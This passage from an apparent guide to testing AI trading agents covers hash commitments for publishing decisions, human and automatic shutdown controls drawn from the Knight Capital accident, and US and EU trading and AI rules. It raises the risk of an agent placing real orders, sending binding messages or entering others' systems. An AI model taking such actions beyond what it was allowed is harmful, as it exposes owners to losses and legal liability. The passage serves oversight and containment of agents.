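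Delaying publication until a position has closed prevents people from copying it while it is open. A delay of a day or two may not be enough, because LiveTradeBench's stock portfolios did about as well with a two-day delay. But late publication also makes it easier for a tester to hide bad results. The tester can avoid this by immediately publishing a hash of each decision, which is a short code computed from the record:

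$$h = H(d \,\|\, r)$$

Here *d* is the decision, *r* is a long random number, ‖ joins them and *H* is the hash function. The tester publishes *h* at once and reveals *d* and *r* later. Anyone can then recompute the code, which wouldn't match if the tester had altered the decision. Readers can also count the codes and notice if the tester never reveals some of the decisions. Without the random number, readers could work out the decision early by computing the codes for "buy", "sell" and "hold".

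A human who can stop the run helps only if they notice the problem in time. On the day of Knight's accident, its software sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff later saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring software couldn't block orders that exceeded the limit. A fictional-money test can have a much stricter automatic rule that shuts the agent down if even one order reaches a real exchange. The human should not step in just because the agent is losing fictional money, since those losses are part of the result.

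### Rules for real orders and messages

Trading rules mostly don't apply while every order stays in the ledger, because the tester isn't taking part in a market, but they do apply once orders are real. According to a speech published by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, anyone who participates in its markets, registered or not, is subject to its prohibitions on fraud, manipulation and disruptive trading.

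For US stocks, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls against erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also cover orders from customers who trade through the broker's access. The broker's limits therefore give an ordinary customer testing an agent some protection, but the customer shouldn't rely on them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first case brought under the rule, which was less than 3% of what Knight had lost on the trades.

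Publishing a false report to see how agents react could also be illegal. Wang and Saxena note that regulators already apply market-manipulation rules to manipulation through social media. A tester can learn the same thing by adding the report only to the agent's private feed.

An agent's messages can create obligations under ordinary contract law. If a wholesaler accepts an order the agent emailed, the agent's owner may have to pay for the goods, even though the money in the ledger is fictional.

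US regulators are still considering how their rules apply when an agent makes the decisions. The CFTC (2026) chose AI and agentic finance as the subject of the first in a series of public forums, on 28 October 2026. One session covered how advanced AI might change derivatives markets, and the other covered which requirements might apply when an agent trades for someone. The CFTC didn't announce any regulatory decision in the agenda, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026).

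At the forum, the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, asked who is accountable for the actions of software that trades for its users. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) describes his example of a refrigerator that stakes ether (locks it up to earn rewards). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he also promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for feedback. Until there is a clearer answer, an owner would be wise to assume responsibility for whatever the agent does.

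Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request information from companies that develop general-purpose models (Article 91) and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). Article 2 exempts testing done before a model or system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Even where the exemption applies, people whose systems an agent entered might be able to bring claims against the tester under other laws.
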